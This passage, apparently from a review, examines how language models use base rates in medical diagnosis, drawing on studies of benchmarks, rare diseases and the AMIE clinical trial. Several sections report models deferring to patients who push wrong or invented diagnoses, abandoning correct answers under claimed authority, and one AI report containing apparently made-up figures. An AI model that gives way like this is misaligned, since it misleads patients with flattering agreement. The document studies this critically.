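A model may be able to estimate a base rate and still not use it. Li and Rui included the base rate in their experiment about Jason the professor but left it out of another, in which they gave models a description of a graduate student called Adam. The models had to estimate the probability that he studied each of three fields: agricultural and veterinary science, business administration, and computer science. Li and Rui wrote the description to resemble a student of agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest field. The models themselves estimated that business has 4 to 10 times as many students as that field, and that computer science has 4 to 7 times as many.

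For the five models tested, the probabilities given to each field correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with ratings of how similar Adam was to a typical student in that field. The probabilities correlated with the base rates at -0.84 to -0.95, so the models tended to give higher probabilities to the rarer fields.

That could be correct if the description fit agricultural and veterinary students several times better than the others, enough to outweigh the base rates. Li and Rui therefore asked the models how probable the description was for students in each field and for students outside it. The answers implied likelihood ratios near 1, which means that Adam's description should hardly have changed the probabilities. A description written to resemble one kind of student may be more informative than that, but the models' answers were still inconsistent with each other.

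GPT-4o also recalled base rates inconsistently. Asked directly, it gave 2 to 4 percent as the share of graduate students in agricultural and veterinary science. When it had to recall the figure while judging Adam, it used anything from 10 to 30 percent. The odds at 20 percent are about eight times the odds at 3 percent. In the headache example, an error of that size would raise the probability of a tumour, given pain on waking, from 0.5 percent to about 4 percent. A model may therefore use a wrong base rate even when it can give the right one, so asking it for the prevalence in a separate conversation doesn't reveal the problem.

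### How models produce a list of diagnoses

Most medical tests of language models require a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, rather than probabilities. In the simplest version, the model reads a case and names 3, 5 or 10 diseases, starting with the most likely. The model can rank the diseases without estimating a probability for any of them.

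The usual score is top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* on the list. Someone has to judge whether a listed diagnosis is correct, because two names can mean the same disease and one can be more specific than the other. Two doctors judged the lists that Hirosawa and colleagues used, and agreed 88.9 percent of the time. They accepted a diagnosis if it matched the final one or was close enough to lead to appropriate treatment. Other researchers use a language model as the judge.

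Top-5 accuracy provides little evidence of how well a model uses base rates because it ignores the order of the first five diagnoses. If the headache user has migraine, a list that starts with a brain tumour and puts migraine fifth counts as fully correct. Top-1 accuracy would count that list as wrong, but whether a higher top-1 score reflects better use of base rates depends on which patients are in the test.

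### Published cases reward rare diseases

Many tests take their patients from published case reports, and journals publish a case because it is unusual or instructive. Suppose that a set of symptoms fits a common disease and a rare one equally well, and that 99 of every 100 patients who have these symptoms have the common one. The odds of the rare disease among published cases are then:

published odds = clinic odds × (chance of publishing a rare case ÷ chance of publishing a common one)

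If journals are 400 times as likely to publish a case of the rare disease as a case of the common one, odds of 1 to 99 in the clinic become 400 to 99 in published cases, or a probability of about 80 percent. A model that always names the rare disease would be right in about 80 percent of published cases and 1 percent of clinic cases, while a model that always names the common disease would be right in about 20 percent of published cases and 99 percent of clinic cases. The first model would therefore score higher on published cases, although the second is more accurate in the clinic.

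In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's diagnoses depend on where it is told the cases come from. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the patient histories and image captions from 322 cases in the journal *Radiology*'s monthly quiz, and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. One prompt gave no setting. Another described the cases as a quiz for radiologists, in which rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones were more likely to appear. A third gave the model the role of a primary care doctor seeing a patient in its clinic.

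| Prompt | Correct diagnosis first, % | Correct diagnosis among the three, % |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 60.2 | 70.2 |
| No setting | 57.8 | 64.9 |
| Primary care | 52.8 | 59.9 |

The differences in the last column are statistically significant. In one case, a woman with a contraceptive coil had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. Claude listed it first when the prompt mentioned the quiz. With the other prompts, Claude suggested the more common pelvic inflammatory disease and did not list actinomycosis.

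Claude scored lower when the prompt falsely said it was in a primary care setting. Fukushima and colleagues describe the setting as incorrect information and compare its effect to an attack that corrupts a model's training data. But a model told it is in a primary care clinic should favour more common diseases, so the lower score is a sign that Claude adjusted its base rates in the right direction. Unlike the quiz prompt, which stated what to expect, the primary care prompt didn't mention that rare diseases are less likely there, so Claude had to supply that knowledge itself.

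The setting changed the overall score by 16 cases out of 322, but the study doesn't show whether that was enough, because nobody knows how large the change should have been. The people who wrote up the cases also wrote the image captions, which may hint at the answer. Claude may also have seen some of the published solutions in training, which would make it less responsive to the setting.

### Rare diseases that models miss

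A model that favours common diseases can miss rare ones, which together affect about 1 in 10 Americans, according to *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to search the hospital notes of 1,000 patients, and found possible rare diseases in 223 of them. Medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145. The researchers then gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases.

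The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the patient's rare disease among its ten guesses in 40 percent of cases and ranked it first in 20 percent. The weakest, Mixtral, listed it in 23 percent. Models did better when the patient's findings overlapped more with the standard description of the disease. This is consistent with the models judging by resemblance, but typical cases would also be easier for a model that reasoned correctly.

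The lists had about 128 findings per patient, many of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease. The prompt asked only for rare diseases, so the models never had to weigh them against common ones. The low scores show that the models had trouble identifying the right rare disease even without that comparison.

Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, simulated conversations between doctors and patients covering 575 rare diseases, using an older expert system to choose the symptoms. GPT-4o read each conversation and listed five diagnoses, which could include common diseases. In the conversations it had helped to write, GPT-4o put the right disease first 29 percent of the time and included it among the five 57 percent of the time.

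Ranking the right disease first only 29 percent of the time isn't necessarily a failure. If a rare infection looks like flu, flu should usually come first, and a model that ranks flu first will lose points on a test in which every patient has a rare disease. Schumacher and colleagues agree that a common disease should often come first. Leaving the rare disease out of a list of five is more worrying, because a doctor who never considers a disease won't test for it. When a smaller model trained on rare diseases gave GPT-4o suggestions, GPT-4o included the right disease in its list 74 percent of the time. It ranked that disease first 33 percent of the time, only slightly more often than before. So the suggestions mostly added missing diseases to the list without moving them to the top.

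### Ordinary patients

A fairer test of base rates would include each condition about as often as a clinic sees it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. They posted their results in March 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication in The Lancet that October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

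The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days beforehand, they described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE kept a working list of diagnoses, chose questions to fill gaps in its information, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis.

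In the March version, AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 55 of the 98 patients (56 percent). The right diagnosis was among its first three for 75 percent of patients and its first seven for 90 percent. Doctors compared AMIE's lists with those of the patients' own clinicians without knowing which was which. They rated the two lists equally good for 67 patients, preferred the clinician's for 18 and AMIE's for 13.

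AMIE's 56 percent is almost the same as Claude's 58 percent on the radiology quiz with no setting, but the two numbers measure different things. The quiz cases were unusual but came with detailed findings. The Boston patients mostly had more ordinary problems, but AMIE couldn't examine them or read their records. A fixed list of the most common causes of each complaint would be a useful baseline. If that list had also contained the answer 90 percent of the time, AMIE's top-7 score would show little more than knowledge of what is common.

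The final diagnoses are also less certain than those in a journal. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and although some didn't have time to read it, others may have adopted a diagnosis from it, which would make AMIE look more accurate. The patients also didn't represent all of primary care, since the study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that Google's parent company funded the study.

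AMIE's internal notes contained a probability for each diagnosis, which the researchers extracted after every turn of the conversation. The probability of its leading diagnosis tended to rise during the conversation, whether or not that diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues found no association between AMIE's confidence and its accuracy. As with Gao's hospital patients, the probabilities might still be right on average, but they don't help a doctor tell which patients AMIE diagnosed correctly.

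The study doesn't report whether AMIE's mistakes tended to favour rare diseases. Some signs suggest that it considered too many diagnoses. Its lists were usually longer than the clinicians', and reviewers rated its plans for tests and treatment as less practical and less cost-effective. Some of the doctors who supervised the chats mentioned broad lists in complex cases and a risk of increasing health anxiety. But Brodeur and colleagues explain the long lists by the fact that AMIE can't examine the patient, which makes a long list reasonable.

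### Too much weight or too little?

GPT-4's estimates for pneumonia and urinary infection were far too high when the question named the disease, as were Llama's for heart failure. None of these diseases is rare, so the pattern looks more like overestimating whichever disease the question is about than like a preference for rare ones. GPT-4o and the open models missed rare diseases, but this was on questions where they had to come up with the names themselves.

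The same model could easily fail to mention a brain tumour when a user asks what could be causing a headache, and then give a tumour far too high a probability when the user asks about one. Overestimation is the more relevant risk when the user has already named the tumour, although most of the direct evidence for it comes from older models.

Some results are also evidence against a general bias towards rare diseases. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* compared GPT-4 with three doctors on 45 written cases, including minor conditions patients could treat themselves. GPT-4 diagnosed 44 correctly and the doctors 41, a difference that could be due to chance. On the minor conditions, the doctors, rather than GPT-4, tended to overdiagnose, for example by diagnosing recurrent mouth ulcers as Behçet's disease, a rare inflammatory disorder.

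To measure whether a model gives rare diseases too much or too little weight, researchers need to include patients without one, so they can count false alarms as well as misses. Every patient in the tests by Eiz AlDin and colleagues and Schumacher and colleagues had a rare disease. The original sample of 1,000 hospital patients included 777 whose notes showed no sign of one. If a rare disease was the main problem for 50 of the 1,000, a model that ranked one first for 300 patients would be giving rare diseases too much weight, even if it found all 50, while a model that ranked one first for only 10 would be giving them too little.

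## Does naming a diagnosis change the model's answer?

If a model overestimates whichever disease a question mentions, it should give different answers for the same symptoms when patients suggest different causes. Researchers have tested this with simulated patients, which are language models instructed to describe a case, name a wrong diagnosis and stick to it. Manoranjan and colleagues published the most informative of these experiments in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026).

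### A patient who keeps insisting

Manoranjan and colleagues started with 1,391 written cases. Of these, 527 came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 864 from DiagnosisArena, a harder set of case reports. They rewrote the cases in the first person, leaving out those whose patients couldn't have told their own story, such as newborns and unconscious people.

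The tested model ranks its five most likely diagnoses before the patient suggests anything, then updates its list after each of the patient's three replies, which must not contain new medical information. The patient argues for one of five things:

- the correct diagnosis
- a close distractor, which is one of the wrong answer options from the original question
- an unrelated disease that shares none of the symptoms in the case
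- a problem with an unrelated organ, such as the gallbladder when the patient has an inflamed heart muscle
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

Four kinds of patient make these arguments. One is anxious and has been reading health forums all night. Another can't face the model's diagnosis and wants a milder one. A third reports that other AI systems disagree, and a fourth claims to have a rare disease that doctors keep dismissing. The two control patients name no disease and only ask practical questions or express vague doubt ("Are you sure?").

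In one conversation, the patient was a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years and was short of breath. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, correctly ranked silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, as the most likely diagnosis. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", a name the researchers had made up. Gemma moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list and left it there. By the end, its confidence in the invented disease was 5 out of 5, and its confidence in silicosis had fallen from 5 to 2.

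### How often the models gave way

Averaged over nine models, the patient's wrong diagnosis ended up first on the list in 23.2 percent of conversations. The rate was 32.1 percent for close distractors, which implies an average of about 19 percent for unrelated and invented diseases. These rates exclude conversations in which the patient named an organ rather than a diagnosis. In another 19.5 percent, the model switched to a diagnosis that was neither its own first choice nor the patient's.

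The table shows how often each model's leading diagnosis had changed after three replies. The last column shows the percentage-point drop in accuracy on the MedQA cases when the patient argued for a close distractor.

| Model | Practical questions only, % | Vague doubt, % | Patient names a close distractor, % | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 11.6 |
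| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.6 | 48.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2 | 63.3 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7 | 40.5 | 48.3 | 17.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 21.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of two popular chatbots, adopted the close distractor in 10.7 and 15.7 percent of conversations, respectively. Claude never adopted an invented disease, while Luna did so 2.8 percent of the time and Gemma 50 percent. Luna often changed its diagnosis, but usually to one the patient hadn't mentioned.

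A changed diagnosis does harm only if the original was right. When the patient argued for a close distractor, Claude kept 79 percent of its correct MedQA diagnoses and Gemma kept 18 percent. Mistral was right only 20 percent of the time to begin with, so its small loss of accuracy doesn't show that it resisted the patient's argument.

A model that weighs the patient's suggestion should adopt it more often when it is correct, because the correct disease fits the symptoms better. Eight of the nine models did, but Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B mostly followed the patient either way. Gemma adopted correct suggestions only 1.4 percentage points more often than close distractors, and Llama 3.1 8B only 4.9 points more often.

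For every model except Gemma, at least 70 percent of the changes came right after the patient's first reply, so persistence mattered less than one might expect. That makes the results more relevant to ordinary users, few of whom will argue with a chatbot three times.

### Doubt that names nothing

The leading diagnosis changed in 65 percent of conversations when the control patient only expressed doubt, and in about 16 percent when the patient only asked practical questions. For the four patients who named something, the average was 42.7 percent. The patient who claimed a rare disease raised that average considerably, at 85.7 percent, so the other three must have averaged about 28 percent.

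Asking "Are you sure?" usually harmed the model's answers more than saying "I read that it might be lupus." A named disease at least gives the model a specific claim to assess and reject.

The adoption rates don't measure the effect of the name alone, because they count every move to the patient's disease, including moves that doubt alone could have caused. A close distractor is often a model's second choice already. If the patient's objection makes the model drop its first choice, the model may move to the distractor whether or not the patient names it. Isolating the effect of the name would require subtracting the rate at which the model moves to the same distractor when the patient only expresses doubt.

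Invented diseases don't have this problem, since no model would come up with Avernex syndrome by itself, but a model can attach the invented name to a real disease. Gemma's full answer in the silicosis case was "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)", and hypersensitivity pneumonitis is a real lung disease. Manoranjan and colleagues count this as adopting the patient's belief. Answers with a description attached account for about 18 points of Gemma's adoption rate for invented diseases on the MedQA cases. A doctor might also suspect that a patient had garbled the name of a real disease, but would ask about it before ranking that disease above silicosis.

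### The patient who claims a rare disease

When the patient claimed a rare disease, models adopted that diagnosis 43.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 to 21.9 percent for the other three patients. Rates for the rare disease ranged from 9.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

This patient explicitly argues against relying on base rates. In the second reply, the patient is instructed to challenge the model's reliance on common diagnoses, with suggested phrases such as "I know statistically but my case is different". Manoranjan and colleagues write that a good model would weigh base rates and the evidence in the case appropriately.

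The experiment doesn't show that models abandon base rates when a patient tells them to. The four patients used different arguments for the same set of diseases, so the "rare disease" was often not rare. The researchers also didn't check whether the models' replies mentioned how common any disease was.

The argument may also contain some evidence, despite the rule against new information. If this patient really has been ill for a long time and has seen many doctors who all gave the same common diagnosis, a common disease that is easy to treat becomes somewhat less likely. Suppose that the common disease starts at 90 percent and the disease the patient names starts at 1 percent, and that people with the named disease are five times as likely to have such a history as people without it. The named disease then rises to about 5 percent, which is worth mentioning but still far less likely than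 the common disease, and an invented disease would stay at zero.

### When the first message names the disease

In all of these conversations, the model had given a diagnosis before the patient suggested one, but the headache user names a tumour in the opening message. If naming it still changes the answer, the suggestion has influenced how the model interprets the case. Pressure to drop an earlier diagnosis can't be the reason, because the model hadn't given one.

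Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They took 1,273 MedQA questions and added one sentence to each that named a wrong answer. In one version, the sentence says the patient is convinced that medical sources support that answer. In another, it says doctors most often give that diagnosis in such cases. Five other versions imitated other biases, for example by mentioning a recent patient with similar symptoms.

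Every model lost accuracy. GPT-4 lost about 5 percent on average across the seven sentences and Llama 2 70B about 20 percent. Averaged across the models, the loss was 18.2 percent for the claim about what doctors most frequently diagnose and somewhere between 8 and 13 percent for the patient's conviction.

Schmidgall and colleagues treat both effects as biases, but the sentence about frequency supplies a false base rate. A good reasoner should use information about how often doctors reached a diagnosis in similar past cases, and should give it more weight than a patient's conviction, as these older models did. The models went wrong mainly because the researchers gave them a false frequency, though a licensing question usually contains enough detail to override a general statistic.

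Two years later, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used the same number of MedQA cases but hid the text from the models. Each model learned about the case from a simulated patient over three rounds of conversation, then chose one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer from the start, emphasised the symptoms that fit it and played down the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with an even-handed patient and with a biased one.

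| Model | Even-handed patient, % | Biased patient, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.2 | 85.1 |

The first six models are the main comparison. Zuo and colleagues tested o1-mini, a reasoning model, separately. With a biased patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. Of its wrong answers, 81 percent matched the patient's wrong diagnosis, so it agreed with the patient's mistake in about 61 percent of all cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16 percent.

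Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one third, the share expected if errors fell at random on the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they chose the most misleading wrong option for the patient to believe, and a model would probably pick it more often than the other two wrong options even if the patient had no opinion. A better baseline would have been how often the model picked that option with the even-handed patient.

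The patient's account also makes it hard to isolate the effect of naming a disease, because it includes the contradictory symptoms but plays them down. Changing how somebody tells the story can be enough to change the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 11 models the same clinical facts in different voices. For one dementia case, 8 of the 11 chose Pick's disease when the account sounded like a doctor's notes, and 8 chose Lewy body dementia when the voice reflected the patient's cultural background, although nobody in the story had suggested either disease.

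Zuo and colleagues describe their biased patient as a stress test, since many real patients are less certain and less consistent. The losses of 7 to 39 points are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in ordinary use. The models tested are also old. Even so, the design is closer to the headache question than Manoranjan's is, because the patient's suspicion is present from the start.

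### Giving up an answer the model knows

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts only cases in which the model's first answer was correct, because a model that changes its diagnosis may never have known the right one. Its test, MED-STRESS, has 800 questions from four medical benchmarks. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already answered every question correctly and agreed on the reasoning.

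The user then applies one of four kinds of pressure for three turns. After three turns, GPT-4o had abandoned its correct answer:

- 16 percent of the time when the user repeatedly asked it to check
- 58 percent when the user presented a wrong answer as the safer choice
- 63 percent when the user gave a plausible but false medical argument
- 96 percent when the user claimed to be a hospital's chief of medicine

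Xiao and colleagues think a model should keep a correct answer when it receives no new evidence. That standard is a little harsh when the chief of medicine disagrees with the model, because a senior doctor's opinion deserves some weight. But this model gave way 96 percent of the time on questions it could answer easily, which is far too much deference. A patient has less authority, so the 96 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would give way when an ordinary user suspects a tumour.

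Manoranjan found that vague doubt changed the diagnosis 65 percent of the time, far more than the 16 percent for repeated checking, but the tasks were very different. Xiao and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o could answer, and they counted only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Manoranjan had models rank diagnoses for cases they often got wrong, and counted any new first choice as a change, even if the old one was wrong.

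Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85 percent of their correct answers under all four kinds of pressure, while the least stable model kept less than 2 percent. GPT-4o kept about 42 percent, although it had been one of the two most accurate models at the start, so medical knowledge isn't enough to prevent a model from abandoning correct answers under pressure.

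### Size, medical training and reasoning

Larger models were less affected by a suggested diagnosis in some of these experiments, but not consistently. In Zuo's simulation, the smaller models lost far more accuracy than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Manoranjan's, Llama 3.3 70B changed its diagnosis less often than Llama 3.1 8B, but lost about as much accuracy because it had more correct answers to lose. When the patient argued for a close distractor, the larger Llama kept 49 percent of its correct diagnoses and the smaller one kept 21 percent.

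A model's family seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3.5 9B changed its diagnosis less often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, whatever the patient believed. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B was far more stable than Qwen3 30B. *Same Illness, Different Voice* reports no sign that larger models were less affected by how the patient told the story.

The best evidence on medical training comes from comparing Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma 27B, since Google built both on the same base model. In Manoranjan's experiment, medical training cut the rate of changed diagnoses from 79 to 48 percent for close distractors and from 92 to 41 percent for vague doubt. It also cut the adoption of invented diseases from 50 to 26 percent. MedGemma was the only model that changed its diagnosis more often in response to a named distractor than to vague doubt, so its training seems to have helped more against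 vague doubt than against specific suggestions.

That result comes from only one pair of models, and other evidence is less encouraging. Xiao and colleagues found that the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 was only slightly more stable than Llama 3.1 8B and still gave up most of its correct answers, so medical training does not necessarily teach a model to disagree with a patient.

Reasoning may help more. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was much more stable than DeepSeek-V3.2, which lacked the same reasoning training, and o1-mini lost only 2 points when the patient in Zuo's study was biased. But Manoranjan and colleagues cite work suggesting that a reasoning model may use its reasoning to justify what the user believes. They switched off the reasoning modes of all their own models, so their results describe quick answers from models that were current in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic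 have since released newer models, and a 2026 model with reasoning switched on may not give way as often as these did.

### Questions from real people

Simulated patients don't talk like real ones. The glass worker in Manoranjan's example tells the model about "eggshell calcification of multiple adenopathies", a phrase hardly any patient would use. Real users provide fewer findings, so the base rate should influence the answer more, and there is less evidence to weigh against a disease the user suggests.

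Real users also ask leading questions. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, about 23 percent of the messages that asked about treatment were leading. For example, a user might ask whether a particular drug would work instead of which drug would be best. That figure covers only questions about treatment, so the share of users who name a diagnosis could be higher or lower.

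*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 real questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. Each question contained a false assumption, which the clinician corrected instead of answering the question as asked. In one illustration, modelled on real posts, a person who has found a small bump under their armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. A doctor replies that lymphoma is quite rare and that the bump could be a harmless skin irritation, while a language model lists treatments including chemotherapy and radiation.

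The researchers gave 100 of the real questions to five models. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it also provided what the user had asked for, as if the assumption were true. Doctors agreed with GPT-5's judgments 93 percent of the time.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption, % | Answered as if it were true, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 |
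| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 80 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 74 |

GPT-5's two figures add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 replies did both. In one example, a woman with diabetes has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned her not to remove it if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Doctors read ten of GPT-5's corrective replies and found that in three, the correction took up 5 percent of the text or less.

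Only some of the false assumptions were diagnoses. Others concerned dangerous diets, for example, or fitness tracker readings. Sambara and colleagues don't report separate figures for diagnoses, but their doctors noticed that when a user assumed a particular disease, such as lymphoma, the models responded to that possibility without first asking about the wider symptoms. The doctors considered this the models' most serious departure from professional practice.

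That is close to what one would expect from a model that neglects base rates, but the replies contain no probabilities. A model could correctly assign lymphoma a very low probability and still list the treatments because the user asked for them. Its reply would then be misleading even though its estimate was fine.

MedRedFlag also can't show whether a model corrects people too often. The researchers searched 33,090 exchanges and took every test question from the about 3 percent in which clinicians had redirected the user, so a model that told every user they were wrong would get a perfect score.

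The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist of 75 with a slow-moving leukaemia. Riley became convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the cancer suddenly turns aggressive, though his oncologist saw nothing in his symptoms, blood tests or scans to suggest it. He believed that the recommended treatment would make it worse, and sent the oncologist a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to support his decision to refuse. A researcher whose work the report cited told the family that it misrepresented his study and contained percentages that seemed made up. By the time Riley agreed to treatment, he was too frail to tolerate much of it. He died in December 2025.

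Manoranjan and colleagues present this as a case of an AI reinforcing a patient's belief, but the belief may have come from the AI. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Riley's son Ben writes that his father believed he had the complication because Perplexity told him so. Without the full conversations, it's impossible to tell whether Riley or Perplexity named the rare disease first. Ben Riley also writes that he doesn't think AI killed his father, who feared hospitals and might have found another reason to refuse.

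### A changed diagnosis is not a probability

These experiments show that a suggestion can change a model's answer. They are much weaker evidence about base rate neglect, because the researchers recorded which diagnosis the model put first and not the probability it assigned to that diagnosis.

Manoranjan's adoption rate counts a model's switch to the patient's suggested diagnosis the same way whether or not the switch is justified. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 40 percent and a close distractor 35 percent. If the patient's belief in the distractor warrants a likelihood ratio of 3, the distractor should rise to about 62 percent and become the most likely diagnosis. If the starting probabilities were instead 90 percent and 1 percent, the same ratio should raise the distractor only to about 3 percent, and ranking it first would be a serious error.

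A close distractor also isn't necessarily a rare disease, because exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right answer, whatever their prevalence. In DiagnosisArena, the correct answer can be as unusual as a uterine tumour with a specific enzyme deficiency. A patient who argues for a more common condition in such a case pushes the model towards the base rate, so a model that agrees is wrong for a reason other than base rate neglect.

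Invented diseases come closer to testing base rate neglect, because their base rate is zero and no amount of conviction can raise a probability of zero. A model that ranks one first has given the patient's suggestion unjustified weight. Six of the seven open models did this at least sometimes, and four of them adopted invented diseases more often than real but unrelated ones. The two commercial models almost never ranked an invented disease first. Still, rejecting a disease that doesn't exist is easier than giving the right weight to one that affects 1 person in 1,000.

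A model that is more certain of its first diagnosis should need stronger evidence to abandon it. In Manoranjan's study, the researchers measured certainty in six of the open models from the probabilities that each model assigned to the names of the candidate diseases. When the patient asked only practical questions, the models abandoned 13 percent of their least certain diagnoses and 2 percent of their most certain ones. When the patient named a disease, certainty protected a diagnosis very little, and the models abandoned 49 percent of their least certain diagnoses and 41 percent of their most certain ones.

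We would expect this result if the suggestion largely replaced the model's earlier estimate instead of combining with it. But the earlier estimate reflects the symptoms as well as the base rate, so we can't tell from the result which of the two the model discounted. The probability the model assigns to a disease's name is also only a rough measure of its belief, because shorter names tend to get higher probabilities.

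### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both how common a disease is and whether the patient names it. Researchers have studied the two separately. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports that a baseline model diagnosed 56 percent of common diseases correctly and 37 percent of rare ones. *MoBayes* (2026) divides 49 diseases into three groups by prevalence and finds that GPT-5.4 did much worse on the rarest group. The patient does not suggest a diagnosis in either comparison. Schmidgall and colleagues used one sentence about frequency and another about the patient's conviction, but never both in the same prompt.

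The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs one set of symptoms that fits both a common disease and a rare one, and three versions of the message: one naming neither disease, one naming only the common disease, and one naming only the rare disease. Each version should go to the model in a separate conversation, and the model should always give a probability for each disease.

For example, suppose that with no suggestion a model gives the user with a headache a 30 percent chance of migraine and a 0.5 percent chance of a tumour. If naming either disease warrants a likelihood ratio of 3, the chance of migraine should rise to 56 percent when the user names it, and the chance of a tumour to 1.5 percent. If the model instead gives 40 percent to whichever disease the user names, the implied ratio is about 1.6 for migraine, which is hardly a problem, but about 133 for the tumour.

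With enough pairs of diseases, researchers could plot the log odds after naming against the log odds before and measure the slope, as Jhang did with stated base rates. The further the slope falls from 1 towards 0, the more naming a disease reduces the difference between common and rare diseases. A slope below 1 could be partly legitimate, because people seldom name an obscure disease without a reason. Researchers could limit this problem by choosing rare diseases that everyone has heard of, such as brain cancer.

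## Why do models favour the possibility the user names?

When a user mentions a tumour, a model might put its probability at 40 percent because it never properly considers the other possible causes. Alternatively, it might accept an assumption in the question, follow a habit of agreement learned in training, or reason its way to an answer it already favours. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can help to distinguish them.

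### One hypothesis in view

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event behind it. Under this idea, which they called support theory, two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Something other than a tumour" covers migraine, eye strain and dozens of other causes, but it brings few of them to mind. The estimate depends on how much support each description seems to have:

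judged probability of a tumour = support for "tumour" ÷ (support for "tumour" + support for "something else")

Suppose a full list of the alternatives would get 199 times as much support as a tumour, which gives the correct answer of 0.5 percent for the user with pain on waking. If the vague phrase "something else" gets only a tenth of that support, the estimated probability of a tumour rises to about 5 percent. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Tversky and Koehler thought that "unpacking" an event, or spelling out its parts, makes it seem more probable by drawing attention to those parts.

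Support theory predicts that separate estimates for all the possible causes of a headache will add up to more than 100 percent. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013) notes that the excess grows as the causes are divided more finely. The theory also predicts that the estimates for "a tumour" and "not a tumour" will add up to 100 percent, so Imannezhad and colleagues' report that GPT-5 follows this rule doesn't count against it. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would involve asking a model about each cause in a separate conversation and adding up the answers.

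Support theory doesn't fit all the human data either. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged death from "disease" to be more probable than death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or another disease. Unpacking "disease" into specific causes lowered the estimate, apparently because the list started with an unlikely one. Reminding a model about meningitis and aneurysms may therefore do little to restore the weight it gives to migraine.

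A related idea in the same paper, the "ignorance prior", is even closer to base rate neglect. People who use it start by giving every alternative they consider the same probability. "Is it a tumour or not?" has two answers, so each starts at 50 percent, or prior odds of 1 to 1. With five named causes, each would start at 20 percent.

A model that considers only one disease may also look for evidence one-sidedly. In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described positive testing, which means checking for what should be present if the hypothesis is true. Wason's players did this when they tried 8-10-12 to test "even numbers going up by two".

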